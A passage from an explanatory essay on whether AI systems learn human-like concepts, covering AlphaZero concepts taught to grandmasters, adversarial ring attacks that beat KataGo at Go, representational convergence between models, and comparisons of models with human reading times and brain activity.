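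Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first checked whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, by training that version on some positions involving the concept and testing it on others. Before training, the earlier version had to rarely choose the same moves as the final one in such positions, and this requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce better than those from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

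In one late layer of AlphaZero with 16,384 activations, the activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's own games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. Both numbers are about half of the maximum, so there is no sign that AlphaZero had to drop human concepts to make room for its own. However, the number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

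Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
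| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four players went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With so few players and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, this is only a proof of concept, as the researchers say. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, and there was no comparison group that studied unrelated positions.

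In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away. AlphaZero then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Chess players already knew each of these ideas, but not the combination. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to label without oversimplifying, so they taught them through examples.

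Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for cases like this. A new word could name a machine concept that people need to learn, or a human concept that people want a machine to follow precisely. To test the idea, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the embeddings of those words. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

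Such a word takes up very little space. In a model of width 4,096 that stores each number in 16 bits, it adds 65,536 bits, though the rest of the model is needed to interpret them. But these tests used length and variety, which are human concepts that anyone can measure, so they don't show that people can learn a word for a concept that only the machine has. The study with the grandmasters comes closer to showing that, but only for concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn.

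### A Go concept that fails under attack

A superhuman program can also represent a human concept in a way that works in almost every game but fails badly in rare cases. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so both players constantly have to judge which groups are safe.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program was trained with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs. Yet it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough positions per move to be superhuman. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring.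 KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

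KataGo's judgement of which groups are safe is faithful in ordinary play, since it could hardly beat professionals otherwise. The judgement isn't robust, because an opponent searching for mistakes can find a type of position in which it is reliably wrong. A rule that counts wooden posts as trees fails in the same way, but KataGo is a real system, and the rules of Go define exactly which groups are safe.

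The weakness persisted as KataGo became more skilled, but there is little evidence that it got worse. Wang and colleagues also trained attackers against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo. An attack that beat a very early version did not work well against later ones, and the attack on the strongest version did not work well against that early one, so different stages of training seem to have had different weaknesses.

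KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. One was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and the other was to build a new program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. New attacks based on rings beat all three repairs.

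| Defence | Games won by the attacker | Search by the defender, in visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| None | 72% | 10 million |
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

A visit is one step of the program's search through possible moves. The figures come from different attackers with different amounts of training, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The repairs made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the defender from the nine rounds in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096.

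### Capacity, architecture or data in Go

A lack of storage is unlikely to be why KataGo misjudges rings. A short computer program can trace a connected group and count the empty points around it, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to beginners how to defend against the attack. KataGo's network also contains some information about rings. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, and found that a few parts of layer 26 differed sharply between them. The network can therefore respond to a ring in at least some positions and still misjudge whether it is safe.

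Convolution alone is not the cause, because a vision transformer lost too. Architecture had been a more plausible explanation because KataGo was a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. Its developer suggested that it had learned a local method of judging groups that breaks down on large ones. The vision transformer tested this directly, and it misjudged rings even on boards of 11 by 11 points, where they can't be very large.

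Limited computation may still contribute. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly. Extra search also helps, as the fall from 97 to 72 per cent shows, but 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. None of the experiments changed only the size of the network. A larger KataGo network that had also trained on ring positions still lost 47 per cent of its games to an updated attack.

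Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to punish the mistake. More data does help against attacks the program has seen, and after the nine rounds of training, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers. But it then lost to attacks that used rings of a slightly different shape, or with different stones inside them, which a person would handle in the same way. The programs seem to have learned many separate lessons about rings instead of the general rule. This is another case of the selection problem, since both the general rule and the separate lessons fit the training games.

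### Whether better models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared model of reality as they grow larger and more capable, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text. One proposed explanation is that a large network is more likely to have room for the best representation, so different large networks end up close to it, while small ones end up with different approximations. If all capable systems do end up with much the same concepts, we should be able to learn something about one by studying another.

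Researchers test for convergence by comparing how items relate to each other within each network, because the individual numbers in two networks have no common meaning. Suppose one network represents the words "cat", "dog" and "lorry", and another represents a picture of each. In both networks, two items are close together and the third is far away. These distances are enough to match the word "lorry" with its picture, but not to match "cat" and "dog" with theirs. If we already know which word and which picture stand for "wolf", we can also match "dog" with the animal picture closer to the wolf picture.

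Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey results of this kind. Aho and colleagues matched pairs of new words and pictures correctly about 80 per cent of the time when 21 other matches were known, and about 90 per cent of the time when 83 were known. Guessing would get 50 per cent. Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model to a language model without any known pairs. Their method labelled 51 per cent of images correctly in a test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10 per cent. The two models clearly share some structure, but the translation between them is far from faithful because it mislabels about half of the images.

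Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched vision models more closely, but the best match scored only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of real differences.

Ramidi and Scharp accept the shared structure but reject the conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. It might come from how researchers train and compare the models, or from how human brains process information. It might also be local to the environments in which people live. People take the photographs and write the captions, so models trained on either reflect human choices about what to record.

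This objection applies only partly to AlphaZero, which had no human data but still developed piece values close to ours. But separate training runs produced some different preferences. In one common opening, Black has two main replies that many players today consider equally good. One run gave the first reply 93 per cent of its preference, while another gave it less than 6 per cent. Systems may converge where one answer is clearly better and differ where several work equally well. If human values include choices between equally good answers, a system could converge with other systems on physics and still not arrive at those values independently.

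Convergence among AI systems also doesn't imply convergence with people. The commenter who argued from lower prediction error expected powerful systems to agree with one another but not with people. To test this prediction, researchers have to compare both better and worse models with human data.

### Larger models and human data

People read unexpected words more slowly. A language model gives each word a probability, and the word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a word with a probability of one in four has a surprisal of 2 bits and one with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10. Surprisal from a language model predicts reading times fairly well. One might expect better models to predict them better, but Oh and Schuler (2023) found the reverse among the larger models they tested, in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer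 Fit to Human Reading Times?*

Names were a large part of the problem. A large model has seen so much text that it can often predict the name of a minor politician or a small town, but most readers can't, so they slow down when they reach it. The model's predictions are less human because it remembers more than people do, much as Centaur recalled more digits.

This doesn't mean that larger models have lost any human concept. Surprisal measures what the model itself expects, and a model can expect a name while representing that most readers would not. A fairer test of the capacity question would be to ask each model which words a typical reader will find surprising, or to train a probe to predict reading times from its activations.

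Comparisons with brain activity give mixed results. Antonello and colleagues found that larger language models are better at predicting brain scans of people processing language. In vision, Linsley and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite trend in *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving Into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex*. As networks became more accurate at classifying photographs, they became worse at predicting how neurons respond in inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that is important for recognising objects.

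A rise or fall in scores of this kind may have little to do with shared concepts. Texture and shape are usually correlated in photographs, so a network that recognises a cat by its fur can predict the activity of neurons that respond to the cat's outline. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) also found that networks whose activations vary along more dimensions tend to get higher scores, though their concepts are not necessarily more like a brain's.

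Linsley and colleagues compared which parts of an image matter to the networks and to the neurons. The more accurate networks relied on different features from those in the brain. When the researchers added a training objective that rewarded networks for using the same parts of an image as people do, the trade-off between accuracy and similarity to the brain disappeared. The networks had enough capacity for the more human features, but training them only to classify photographs did not favor those features.
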